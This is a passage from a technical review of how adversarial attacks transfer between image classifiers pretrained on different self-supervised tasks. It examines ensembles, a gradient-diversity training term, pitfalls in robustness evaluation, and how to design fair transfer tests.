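| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 64.3 | 13.2 | 80 |

The ranking stays the same in the last column, which adjusts for the lower clean accuracy of the adversarially trained targets. Against these targets, the adversarially trained version of a source beat the ordinary version in all 32 pairings, usually by a wide margin.

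The advantage of adversarially trained source models was smaller against ordinary targets, and it disappeared when the two architectures were closely related. Attacks made on an ordinary DenseNet121 reduced an ordinary DenseNet201 to 8.5% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for attacks made on the adversarially trained DenseNet121. Ordinary sources also produced stronger attacks when transferring from EfficientNet-B0 to EfficientNet-B7 and from the smallest vision transformer to a larger one. These exceptions matter here because most controlled comparisons of pretext tasks use a single architecture.

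Awad and colleagues think adversarially trained networks rely on the same meaningful parts of objects. Their maps of the pixels that influenced DenseNet121's predictions highlight an ostrich's head, body and legs when the network is adversarially trained, and feather texture and background when it is trained normally. This fits the robust features explanation, but a few maps are weak evidence for a claim about 36 architectures.

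The study's large perturbations limit what we can infer from it about Chen and colleagues' classifiers. Awad and colleagues trained their networks with perturbations of up to 2/255 but attacked them at up to 16/255. Their adversarially trained DenseNet121 had already dropped from 63.5% to 8.1% accuracy under white-box PGD at 5/255, so these networks have almost no robustness left at 16/255.

Crawford and colleagues found that at 8/255, the perturbation limit used in training, attacks made on an adversarially trained network affected copies trained with other seeds less often than attacks made on an ordinary network did. The gap nearly closed only at much larger limits. Adversarially trained networks may well share robust features, but an attacker needs a large perturbation to exploit them reliably.

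Chen and colleagues measured transfer only between adversarially trained classifiers of the same architecture, at the perturbation limit used in training, so their rates cannot be used to estimate transfer between ordinary classifiers with different pretext tasks. Awad and colleagues' results might suggest that ordinary classifiers share fewer failures than adversarially trained ones, but Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that they share more.

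### What averaging can and cannot do

The two linear classifiers used earlier to explain transfer, with weights (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 1), also show how an ensemble helps. An attacker who can change each input by up to $\epsilon$ can cut either classifier's score by $4\epsilon$. Averaging the two gives weights (2, 0, 1), so the same attacker can cut the average score by only $3\epsilon$. If both scores start at 0.1, each classifier alone fails at $\epsilon = 0.025$, while the average does not fail until about 0.033.

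All of that gain comes from the second input, where the classifiers disagree. The attacker can leave that input unchanged and lower the other two, which hurts both classifiers. Averaging the classifiers does not protect against a perturbation that shifts all their outputs in the same direction.

For $\ell_2$ attacks there is a simple formula. Suppose $M$ members have gradients of equal length and every pair has cosine $c$. If curvature is negligible, the best attack on the average has this fraction of the effect that a white-box attack has on a single member:

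$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)c}{M}}$$

With three members whose gradients have a pairwise cosine of 0.9, the fraction is 0.97, so the ensemble barely helps. If the gradients are perpendicular, the fraction falls to 0.58, but an attacker who can make the perturbation 1.73 times as large still recovers the full effect.

The gradients could also point in opposing directions and cancel out. The formula then gives a very small effect, but a small gradient at one image doesn't prove that the ensemble is robust there, because the gradients may stop cancelling a short distance away. PGD may fail to find an adversarial example that exists nearby.

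### The diversity term

Chen and colleagues combined their pretext tasks in two ways. In the first, they averaged the outputs of three finished classifiers. In the second, they pretrained a single network on all three tasks together, with shared lower blocks and a separate output branch for each task, and then fine-tuned the shared blocks into one classifier. The second method is an ensemble only of tasks, because it uses a single classifier at test time.

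For the joint pretraining they added a term that measures how different the three tasks' gradients are:

$$g = \log\det\left(G^\top G\right)$$

Each column of $G$ is the gradient of one pretext loss with respect to the input, scaled to length one. The entries of $G^\top G$ are therefore the cosines between the gradients. For two tasks with cosine $c$,

$$g = \log\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & c\\ c & 1\end{pmatrix} = \log(1-c^2)$$

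Perpendicular gradients ($c=0$) give $g$ its maximum value, 0. A cosine of 0.5 gives −0.29 and 0.9 gives −1.66, and $g$ falls without limit as the gradients become parallel. For three tasks whose pairwise cosines are all 0.9, $g$ is −3.58.

Since $c$ is squared, a cosine of −0.9 also gives −1.66. The term therefore counts opposed gradients as no more diverse than aligned ones, although opposed gradients would make it harder for an attacker to raise both losses.

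The full objective gives each task its own perturbation $\delta^{(i)}$:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\lVert\delta^{(i)}\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{3}\ell^{(i)}\left(\theta, x+\delta^{(i)}\right)+\lambda g\right]$$

$\ell^{(i)}$ is the loss on task $i$, $\theta$ denotes all the weights, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the importance of the diversity term. The inner maximum favours perturbations at which the three gradients are nearly perpendicular, which matches the stated aim of defending the network against attacks from diverse directions.

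The outer minimum is harder to reconcile with the word "diversity" because, as printed, it trains the weights to make $g$ smaller, which would push the gradients towards being parallel. The formula makes the training attacks diverse but does not train the network to have diverse gradients.

Kucer, Oyen and Kenyon (2021), in *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness*, offer some support for the idea that diverse training attacks help. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a pretext task as well as the labels. When they used the pretext loss only to update the weights, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 44.5%, about the same as the 44.7% for ordinary adversarial training. When they also used it to generate the training attacks, robust accuracy rose to 48.1%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

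Kucer and colleagues compare this to training on attacks from an ensemble. Rotation and jigsaw gave similar improvements, so the choice of pretext task seems to have mattered less than using its loss in the attack.

### What the ensembles scored

These are Chen and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. All figures are in per cent.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
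|---|---|---|
| Selfie | 86.02 | 51.05 |
| Rotation | 85.66 | 50.40 |
| Jigsaw | 83.74 | 48.83 |
| Joint pretraining, no diversity term | 84.44 | 49.53 |
| Joint pretraining with diversity term | 83.00 | 52.22 |
| Average of Jigsaw and Rotation | 85.36 | 53.08 |
| Average of Jigsaw and Selfie | 85.64 | 53.32 |
| Average of Rotation and Selfie | 86.51 | 53.83 |
| Average of all three | 86.04 | 54.64 |

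Pretraining on the tasks jointly without the diversity term produced a model slightly less robust than the average single-task model. Adding the term raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points, to 1.17 points above Selfie, but the resulting model had the lowest clean accuracy in the table.

A lead of 1.17 points is small for what seems to be a single training run. The two Jigsaw results in the same paper differ by about 0.8 points, and the researchers tuned $\lambda$ by trying several values. In another of their experiments, a Rotation model pretrained on randomly noised images instead of adversarially reached 51.25%, which cuts the lead to less than a point.

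*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) retested the joint method on a ResNet-18. After full adversarial fine-tuning, the model reached 81.19% clean accuracy, with 51.52% on one measure of robustness and 48.13% on a stricter one. The method evidently works about as well on a smaller network, but the result does not show whether the diversity term or the mixture of tasks was responsible.

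Averaging finished classifiers worked better. The average of all three classifiers was 3.59 points more robust than Selfie, with the same clean accuracy. It took 144 epochs of fine-tuning in total, compared with 56 for the jointly pretrained model, and it runs three networks on every image.

### How strong was the attack on the average?

The 54.64% figure means little unless the attack targeted the ensemble's average, because an attack that uses only one member's gradients makes the ensemble look more robust than it is. Neither the main paper nor the guide to Chen and colleagues' published code specifies which gradients the attack used.

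In the reported transfer results, at least one of the other two models fails on about 4,441 of the 10,000 test images when the attacks are made on the Selfie model. Both are right on the rest, so a majority vote of the three would be right on at least 55.6%. The ensemble's reported accuracy of 54.64% is lower, which suggests that it faced a stronger attack than one transferred from Selfie. This inference is uncertain because the ensemble averages predictions instead of taking a vote, so one very confident wrong model can outweigh two less confident correct ones.

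The ensemble's AutoAttack score on RobustBench, 51.56%, supports the same conclusion. It is about three points lower than the score under 20-step PGD, but AutoAttack is a harsher test, so the drop does not mean that the ensemble lost its advantage over its members. The drop is also typical. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, several well-tested adversarially trained networks scored 2.5 to 5 points lower than their original papers had reported, while defences with badly flawed evaluations often lost more than 20. If Chen and colleagues had tested the averaged ensemble with a much weaker attack, the drop would probably have been larger.

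The leaderboard has no AutoAttack scores for the ensemble's three members, so it cannot confirm the gain of 3.59 points. The closest comparison is a single ResNet-50 from a public code library, which has 49.25% accuracy under AutoAttack and 87.03% clean accuracy. The ensemble's accuracy under AutoAttack is 2.3 points higher, but the training recipes differ, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

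Later training methods made a single model more robust than the ensemble. The leaderboard includes a ResNet-18 from 2022 with 52.48% accuracy under AutoAttack and almost the same clean accuracy as the ensemble. AutoAttack scores are upper limits on robustness. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) tested 45 leading defences with an automatically assembled set of attacks and measured lower robustness than the strongest known evaluation for 29 of them.

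### Would any three models do?

Averaging usually helps a little whatever the members are, so the important control is an ensemble of three classifiers with the same pretext task and different seeds. Chen and colleagues' main paper doesn't include this control, so it is unclear how much of their 3.59-point gain comes from using different pretext tasks and how much from simply combining three adversarially trained networks.

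The results for pairs give little evidence that the choice of tasks mattered. Each pair was between 3.1 and 3.5 points more robust than the mean of its two members. Attacks transferred least between Selfie and Jigsaw, so that pair should have gained the most from averaging, but its gain was in the middle of this range. Adding a third model to a pair brought a smaller gain of 1.2 points on average, as one would expect from averaging similar models.

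A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion. Between 65% and 70% of a white-box attack's effect transferred between the three classifiers. If we treat those shares as cosines in the formula above, averaging three models should weaken the best attack by 11% or 12%. The measured reduction was 10%, as PGD added 35.0 points of error to the members on average and 31.4 to the ensemble.

The agreement may be partly luck, since error rates are not cosines and the attacks used an $\ell_\infty$ limit. But the same calculation works for Mądry and colleagues' networks, which differed only in seed. There, 62% to 67% of the effect transferred, which predicts a reduction of 12% to 14%. So I expect three Rotation models with different seeds to gain about as much as Chen and colleagues' ensemble did.

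Chen and colleagues' three classifiers all share one architecture, and using different architectures might make the ensemble more diverse. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 architectures by how well attacks transfer between them, and reports that choosing a different architecture produces more diverse models than retraining the same one with other starting weights or settings.

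### Ensembles trained to be different

Other ensembles depend much more on diversity. ADP, which inspired Chen and colleagues' term, applies a similar determinant to the members' scores for wrong classes. Training rewards the members for spreading those scores differently from one another, so that a perturbation is less likely to push them all towards the same mistake. DVERGE extracts the fragile patterns that each member relies on and trains the other members to resist them.

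Without adversarial training, such an ensemble has little other defense if an attacker finds a perturbation that fools every member. Stronger white-box attacks later removed most of the robustness first reported for ADP. In *TRS*, the ensemble with perpendicular gradients but no smoothness penalty failed completely. Chen and colleagues' average is safer in this respect because each member alone keeps about half its accuracy under PGD.

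Supporters of diversity training can reply that many attackers have no access to the ensemble's weights. DVERGE mainly targets this situation. An attacker who works from an outside model cannot compute the gradient of the ensemble's average and must rely on the perturbation fooling enough members. If the members have different weaknesses, a perturbation that fools one may leave the others correct.

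This argument for the approach is reasonable, but the benefit depends on which model the attacker has. If the attacker has only the Selfie classifier, Chen and colleagues' figures imply that a majority vote of all three classifiers would be right on between 55.6% and 66.5% of the attacked images. The Rotation classifier alone would be right on 61.1%. Adding the other two could raise or lower accuracy, because one of them is the model the attacker used.

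## How to design a transfer evaluation

Chen and colleagues' Rotation classifier was right on 61.1% of the images altered to fool the Selfie classifier. Its robust accuracy may be much lower, because a different source model or a better attack might have fooled it on more of those images. A transferred image that fools the target proves that the target has a weakness, but if the image doesn't fool it, the target may be robust on that image, the source may be a poor stand-in for the target, or the attack may be weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the same asymmetry for defences in general in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. One working attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can work.

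Let $c(x')$ be 1 if the target classifies the image $x'$ correctly and 0 if it does not. Let $S(x)$ be every version of image $x$ that the rules allow, including the original, and $T(x)$ the versions that the researcher tried. Since $T(x)$ is part of $S(x)$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{x'\in S(x_i)} c(x') \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{x'\in T(x_i)} c(x')$$

The left side is the target's true robust accuracy over $n$ images, and the right side is its measured accuracy under transferred attack. The measured value is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy against a stronger attacker, and the bound can be loose, as it was for Mądry and colleagues' hardened network.

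A transfer test cannot replace a white-box test, because robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to attackers who know less, but not the reverse (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Carlini and colleagues also insist on adapting the attack to the defence, because researchers developed the existing attacks and their default settings on older defences. For an ensemble of pretext tasks, an adapted attack follows the gradient of the average output instead of one member's gradient. For an encoder that hides random patches or adds noise, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

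### When a transferred attack beats a white-box attack

A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, including reusing the transferred image, so white-box attacks should succeed at least as often. If they do not, the target's gradients are probably a poor guide to its weaknesses.

Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated and describe three causes. Some defences include an operation with no usable derivative. Others behave randomly at test time, so a single gradient is unreliable. In very long computations, the gradient can shrink to almost zero or become extremely large. Seven of the nine defences they examined from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference relied on obfuscated gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training showed no sign of obfuscated gradients.

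Gradients are also suspect if a single-step attack beats a many-step one, if random search finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or if raising the perturbation limit does not increase the success rate. With no limit, an attack should succeed on every image, since the attacker could replace the image with a different one.

Gradients can also fail without any deliberate defence. For the usual cross-entropy loss $L$, the gradient is

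$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, $p_i$ is the probability computed from the scores, and $y$ is the correct class. If the network is so confident that the computer rounds the probability of every wrong class to 0, every term vanishes and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy that still had 79.67% under their version of PGD with this loss. AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant changes none of the network's answers, but it made ordinary PGD much more effective.

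In another of their tests, the strongest attack used no gradients. The network had 79.28% clean accuracy, and its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The two versions of PGD in AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and the gradient-based FAB attack had no effect. Square Attack, which only queries the network, reduced accuracy to 20.44%. A transferred attack can expose the same problem because it takes its gradients from another model. Carlini and colleagues recommend a source model as similar to the target as possible, such as the same network without its defence.

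Comparing the attacks image by image can reveal white-box failures that averages hide. Suppose a white-box attack fools the target on 60 of 100 images and a transferred attack fools it on 30, but the white-box attack failed on ten of those 30. The totals look normal, yet the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples for at least ten images. A researcher can then double the number of steps, change the loss, or start the white-box search from the transferred images.

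If the source model's gradients are faulty, the attack fails on every target, and the models may seem to share no weaknesses. A researcher should therefore confirm that each attack works on its own source model before trying it on any other.

### What the attacker knows and what counts as success

The protocol first describes the attacker. For models that differ in pretext task, the most important detail is whether the attacker has the target's backbone, because attacks transfer much better when the source and target share one. The description should also cover the attacker's access to training images, labels and the target's outputs.

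*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo et al., 2023) assumes an attacker who knows the target's training data but nothing else, including how the target resizes and crops its inputs. The researchers therefore apply each target's usual processing to the altered images. For a basic attack generated on a ResNet-50, this raised the targets' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, so studies that skip the processing slightly exaggerate the threat. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge et al., 2026) adds that researchers should save altered images as ordinary image files before testing them, because a real attacker would usually have to, and saving rounds each colour value to a whole level.

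How well an attack transfers also depends on the attacker's goal. In Wang and colleagues' tests, images altered by the OPS attack using a ResNet-50 caused a vision transformer to give a wrong answer 90.6% of the time, but to give a specific wrong answer chosen in advance only 13.0% of the time. Another attack, L2T, caused fewer errors overall (63.2%) but produced the chosen answer more often (41.5%).

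The next measures to report are clean accuracy and net transfer rates, because raw rates include mistakes that the target makes without an attack. Wang and colleagues report raw success rates of 39.7% against an adversarially trained network and 7.5% against the ordinary vision transformer for I-FGSM, which is essentially PGD without a random starting point. Most of the 39.7% is probably clean error, because adversarially trained networks often misclassify clean ImageNet photographs (one that Croce and Hein tested was wrong on 36.6%). The fivefold difference is therefore probably a misleading measure of how vulnerable the two networks are.

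The fooling rate that Gu and colleagues describe is the share of altered images fooling the source that also fool the target, and it can make a stronger attack look worse. If a weak attack fools the source on 20 images and the target on 10 of them, its fooling rate is 50%. If a stronger attack fools the source on 80 images and the target on 32 of them, its rate is only 40%, although it fools the target on more than three times as many images.

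Li and colleagues avoid clean errors by using 5,000 images that all ten of their models classify correctly. This makes the rates easy to compare but removes the hardest images, so transfer may be lower than on a full test set.

Random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation is a useful control for untargeted attacks. If noise alone makes the target model misclassify an image, that image was already close to a decision boundary, so a successful transfer on it is weak evidence that the two models rely on the same pattern.

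### Choosing the models

Each pretext task needs at least two models whose seeds differ from the start of pretraining. Transfer between these models shows how much two networks differ when the task stays the same. Two classifiers fine-tuned from one Rotation backbone share their starting weights, so using them as the baseline would exaggerate the effect of changing the pretext task.

Repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment with two seeds per task would take six classifiers. These give 30 ordered source-target pairs, of which six share a pretext task and 24 do not. Adding two classifiers with no pretraining would show how much transfer to expect from the shared architecture, images and labels alone.

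The researcher can then vary the pretext task, architecture, pretraining data and fine-tuning one at a time, because a difference in transfer could otherwise come from any of them. In Li and colleagues' study, the vision transformers ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but were trained differently. I-FGSM attacks made on each of the three left the other models with similar average accuracies, between 89.6% and 90.3%. With a stronger attack designed for transformers, the average accuracy was 35.9% for attacks made on ViT-B, 24.7% for BEiT-B and 18.6% for DeiT-B. Training evidently affects how well attacks transfer, but the comparison does not show which part of the training matters.

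The most useful comparison for studying the effect of fine-tuning is between a linear probe and a fully fine-tuned classifier trained from each backbone. If attacks transfer well between the fully fine-tuned classifiers but poorly between the probes, the shared weaknesses probably come from fine-tuning.

An evaluation needs to test every pair of models in both directions, because transfer in one direction does not predict transfer in the other. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, attacks made on a ResNet-50 left ViT-B with 48.32% accuracy, while attacks made on ViT-B left the ResNet-50 with 30.00%.

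### Choosing and tuning the attack

Ordinary PGD is a poor choice for a transfer test because it can fit the perturbation too closely to the source. Attacks built to transfer try to prevent this. One common method adds momentum, which combines the current gradient with earlier ones:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\,g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t)}{\lVert\nabla_x L(x_t)\rVert_1}$$

Here $x_t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, and $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier direction $g_t$ to keep. The attack then changes each pixel value according to the sign of $g_{t+1}$. Other methods randomly resize, shift or otherwise transform the image before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact view.

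The choice of attack can reverse a study's conclusion. Wang and colleagues generated adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and tested them on a vision transformer. I-FGSM succeeded 7.5% of the time, its momentum version 14.5% and OPS 90.6%, although all three succeeded more than 99% of the time on the ResNet-50. Success on the source model is necessary for a fair test, but it does not show that an attack transfers well.

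Li and colleagues found a similar gap at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. On average over ten source models, I-FGSM left the targets with 91.58% accuracy, while the best combination of simple additions left them with 42.42%. That combination used momentum, random noise, resizing, shifting and random dropping of perturbation patches. Adding more transformations did not always help, since rescaling the pixel values as well raised the targets' accuracy to 43.12%.

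An attack such as OPS would be a better test than PGD of whether DINO and MAE encoders share few weaknesses. A study should include at least two different attacks, since Mamede and colleagues found that transfer depended mostly on a shared architecture for one attack and on shared pretraining and training images for another. The choice of loss also matters, because an attack on a pretraining loss may not disturb the features the classifier uses.

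Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation limit instead of reporting accuracy at a single limit. In a transfer test, the plot also shows whether two pairs of models differ at every limit or only at the one the researcher chose.

Researchers should tune the attack on models other than the target. If they choose the step size or the stopping point by watching the target's errors, they use information that the attacker would not have, and the measured transfer rate will be too high. For transfer from Rotation to Jigsaw, they could choose the settings on a Selfie model and leave them fixed.

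A transfer evaluation should test attacks on both images and models that were not used to tune them. Li and colleagues tuned their attacks on 500 images that they did not use for testing, but they used the same group of models for both tuning and the main test. They therefore repeated the test on 15 new models. Their conclusions held, except that a different combination of attack and source performed best.

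### The worst case over several sources

The last step is to count the images on which an attack from at least one source succeeds. Suppose a target correctly classifies 100 clean images. Attacks from a Selfie model fool it on images 1 to 30, attacks from a Rotation model on images 21 to 50, and attacks from a Jigsaw model on images 41 to 70. Each source has a success rate of 30%, so the average is also 30%. But each of images 1 to 70 has at least one successful attack, so all three attacks fail on only 30 images.

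| Source | Images on which it fools the target | Success rate | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfie | 1–30 | 30% | 70% |
| Rotation | 21–50 | 30% | 70% |
| Jigsaw | 41–70 | 30% | 70% |
| Any of the three | 1–70 | 70% | 30% |

The combined rate would have been 30% if all three sources had fooled the target on images 1 to 30, and 90% if their successes had not overlapped. The individual rates would be the same in both cases, so a study should save the result for every image.

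Combining several white-box attacks often adds little because they all work on the same model. All four attacks in AutoAttack together left 18.50% accuracy on the network where Square Attack alone left 20.44%. Combining source models can add far more. In the AutoAttack tests by Mamede and colleagues, the average success rate rose from 7.2% with a single source to 91.9% when a success from any of the 59 other detectors counted. It was still 29.7% without the sources most similar to the target.

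The combined rate never falls when sources are added, so a fair comparison needs the same number of sources in each group. With two seeds for each of three pretext tasks, every target has one source with the same task and four with different tasks. The four will probably have a higher combined rate even if the pretext task makes no difference, so the comparison needs to use only one of them.

The worst case also overstates what an attacker could expect. Someone who has 59 altered versions of an image and no access to the target's answers does not know which one will work. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) argues that it is hard to predict whether a particular adversarial example will transfer, which makes transfer less useful to an attacker who cannot risk a failed attempt. An attacker who can keep uploading versions after each failure can approach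 the combined rate, but if the first failure gets the account blocked, the rate for a source chosen in advance is more relevant. Researchers should report both rates, since the combined rate gives the tighter limit on the target's robustness.

### Sampling error and training runs

Attacks made on Chen and colleagues' Selfie model left the Rotation model wrong on 38.92% of images and the Jigsaw model wrong on 38.96%. Each rate comes from 10,000 images, so its standard error is about

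$$\sqrt{\frac{0.39\times 0.61}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0049$$

or half a percentage point. An approximate 95% range for either rate is one point on each side, so a difference of 0.04 points means nothing.

Both models received the same altered images, which allows a more precise comparison. If the Venn diagram's percentages are shares of each model's failures, 545 images fooled only the Rotation model and 549 fooled only the Jigsaw model. The difference is then four images, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{545+549}\approx 33$.

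For a rate near 39%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 images and 3 with 256. Testing more images reduces this error but not the variation between training runs, which may explain the gap between Chen and colleagues' two sets of Jigsaw results. Estimating how large that variation usually is requires training more models.

A large number of source-target pairs can also make a result look more precise than it is. Mamede and colleagues had 3,540 ordered pairs for each attack but only 60 detectors, so a single unusual detector could affect 118 pairs. To account for this, they recalculated the result with each detector removed in turn, both as a source and as a target. Their 95% interval for the effect of shared pretraining under CW-EOT was 16.4 to 26.1 percentage points, so the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. They also adjusted for running 19 statistical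 tests, since with that many tests one may look significant by chance.

An experiment with six classifiers would have even fewer independent models, and each would appear in ten of the 30 pairs. It could detect a large effect of the pretext task but probably not a difference of two or three points.

### What benchmarks reveal about unfair comparisons

A transfer test depends on a strong attack, but papers that propose attacks can also overstate progress. Li and colleagues compared more than 30 methods in the TA-Bench benchmark. Three of them, VT, IR and TAIG, compute several gradients at each step from randomly altered copies of the image and combine them with a further technique. VT, for example, computes 20 gradients from noisy copies. For each method, they built a simple baseline with the same kind of random changes and the same number of gradient computations. All three baselines transferred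 better than the methods. Most of the benefit of these methods therefore seems to come from averaging gradients over altered images, not from the techniques the original papers emphasised.

A weak baseline can also make a method look more useful than it is. NAA attacks the internal features that contribute most to the source's answer. Adding it to I-FGSM lowered the targets' average accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%, the best result among the methods of its type that the researchers could run on all ten sources. Adding it to their stronger combination gave no improvement on average. Accuracy was 42.60% with NAA and 42.42% without it, though NAA may still help with particular source models.

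Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 attacks and found that some newer ones did worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM, which is VT with momentum, had an average success rate of 52.7%, while two later attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. VMI-FGSM had itself done worse than a simpler baseline in TA-Bench. Wang and colleagues also criticise papers that compare attacks based on image transformations only with attacks that change the gradient calculation, because attacks based on image transformations usually transfer better.

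The averages in the review include success on the source model, so they are not pure transfer rates. For I-FGSM, excluding the source model lowers the average from 27.7% to 21.7%. VMI-FGSM still ranks above the two later attacks when the source model is excluded, because all three succeed on it almost every time.

Some of the progress is real. OPS averages 91.2% in the same benchmark, or about 90% excluding the source model, and its advantage over momentum alone is far too large to be sampling error. But OPS combines gradients from many altered copies of the image. A fair test would allow the older attacks as many gradient computations as OPS, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how many each attack uses.

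The benchmark also includes dSVA, the generator attack on DINO and MAE features. It averages 58.5%, compared with 75.1% for LTP, an earlier generator attack on a ResNet-50. Since both the source and the attack differ, the gap does not show that DINO and MAE are poor sources. Using LTP's training method on the two self-supervised encoders would help separate the effect of the source from that of the attack.

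### Matching the comparison to the claim

| Claim | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| Attacks transfer between two pretext tasks | Net transfer rates in both directions, compared with random noise of the same size |
| Changing the pretext task reduces transfer | Pairs with different tasks against pairs with the same task and different seeds, with everything else fixed |
| The shared weaknesses come from pretraining | Linear probes and fully fine-tuned classifiers on the same backbones, plus models without pretraining |
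| A target resists transferred attacks | The worst case per image over many sources, with several attacks built to transfer |
| A target is robust | White-box attacks adapted to the target, as well as transferred attacks |
| A new attack transfers better | Older attacks with the same image transformations and number of gradient computations, on targets that nobody used for tuning |
| An attacker could rely on transfer in practice | The success rate of a source and attack chosen before seeing any of the target's answers |
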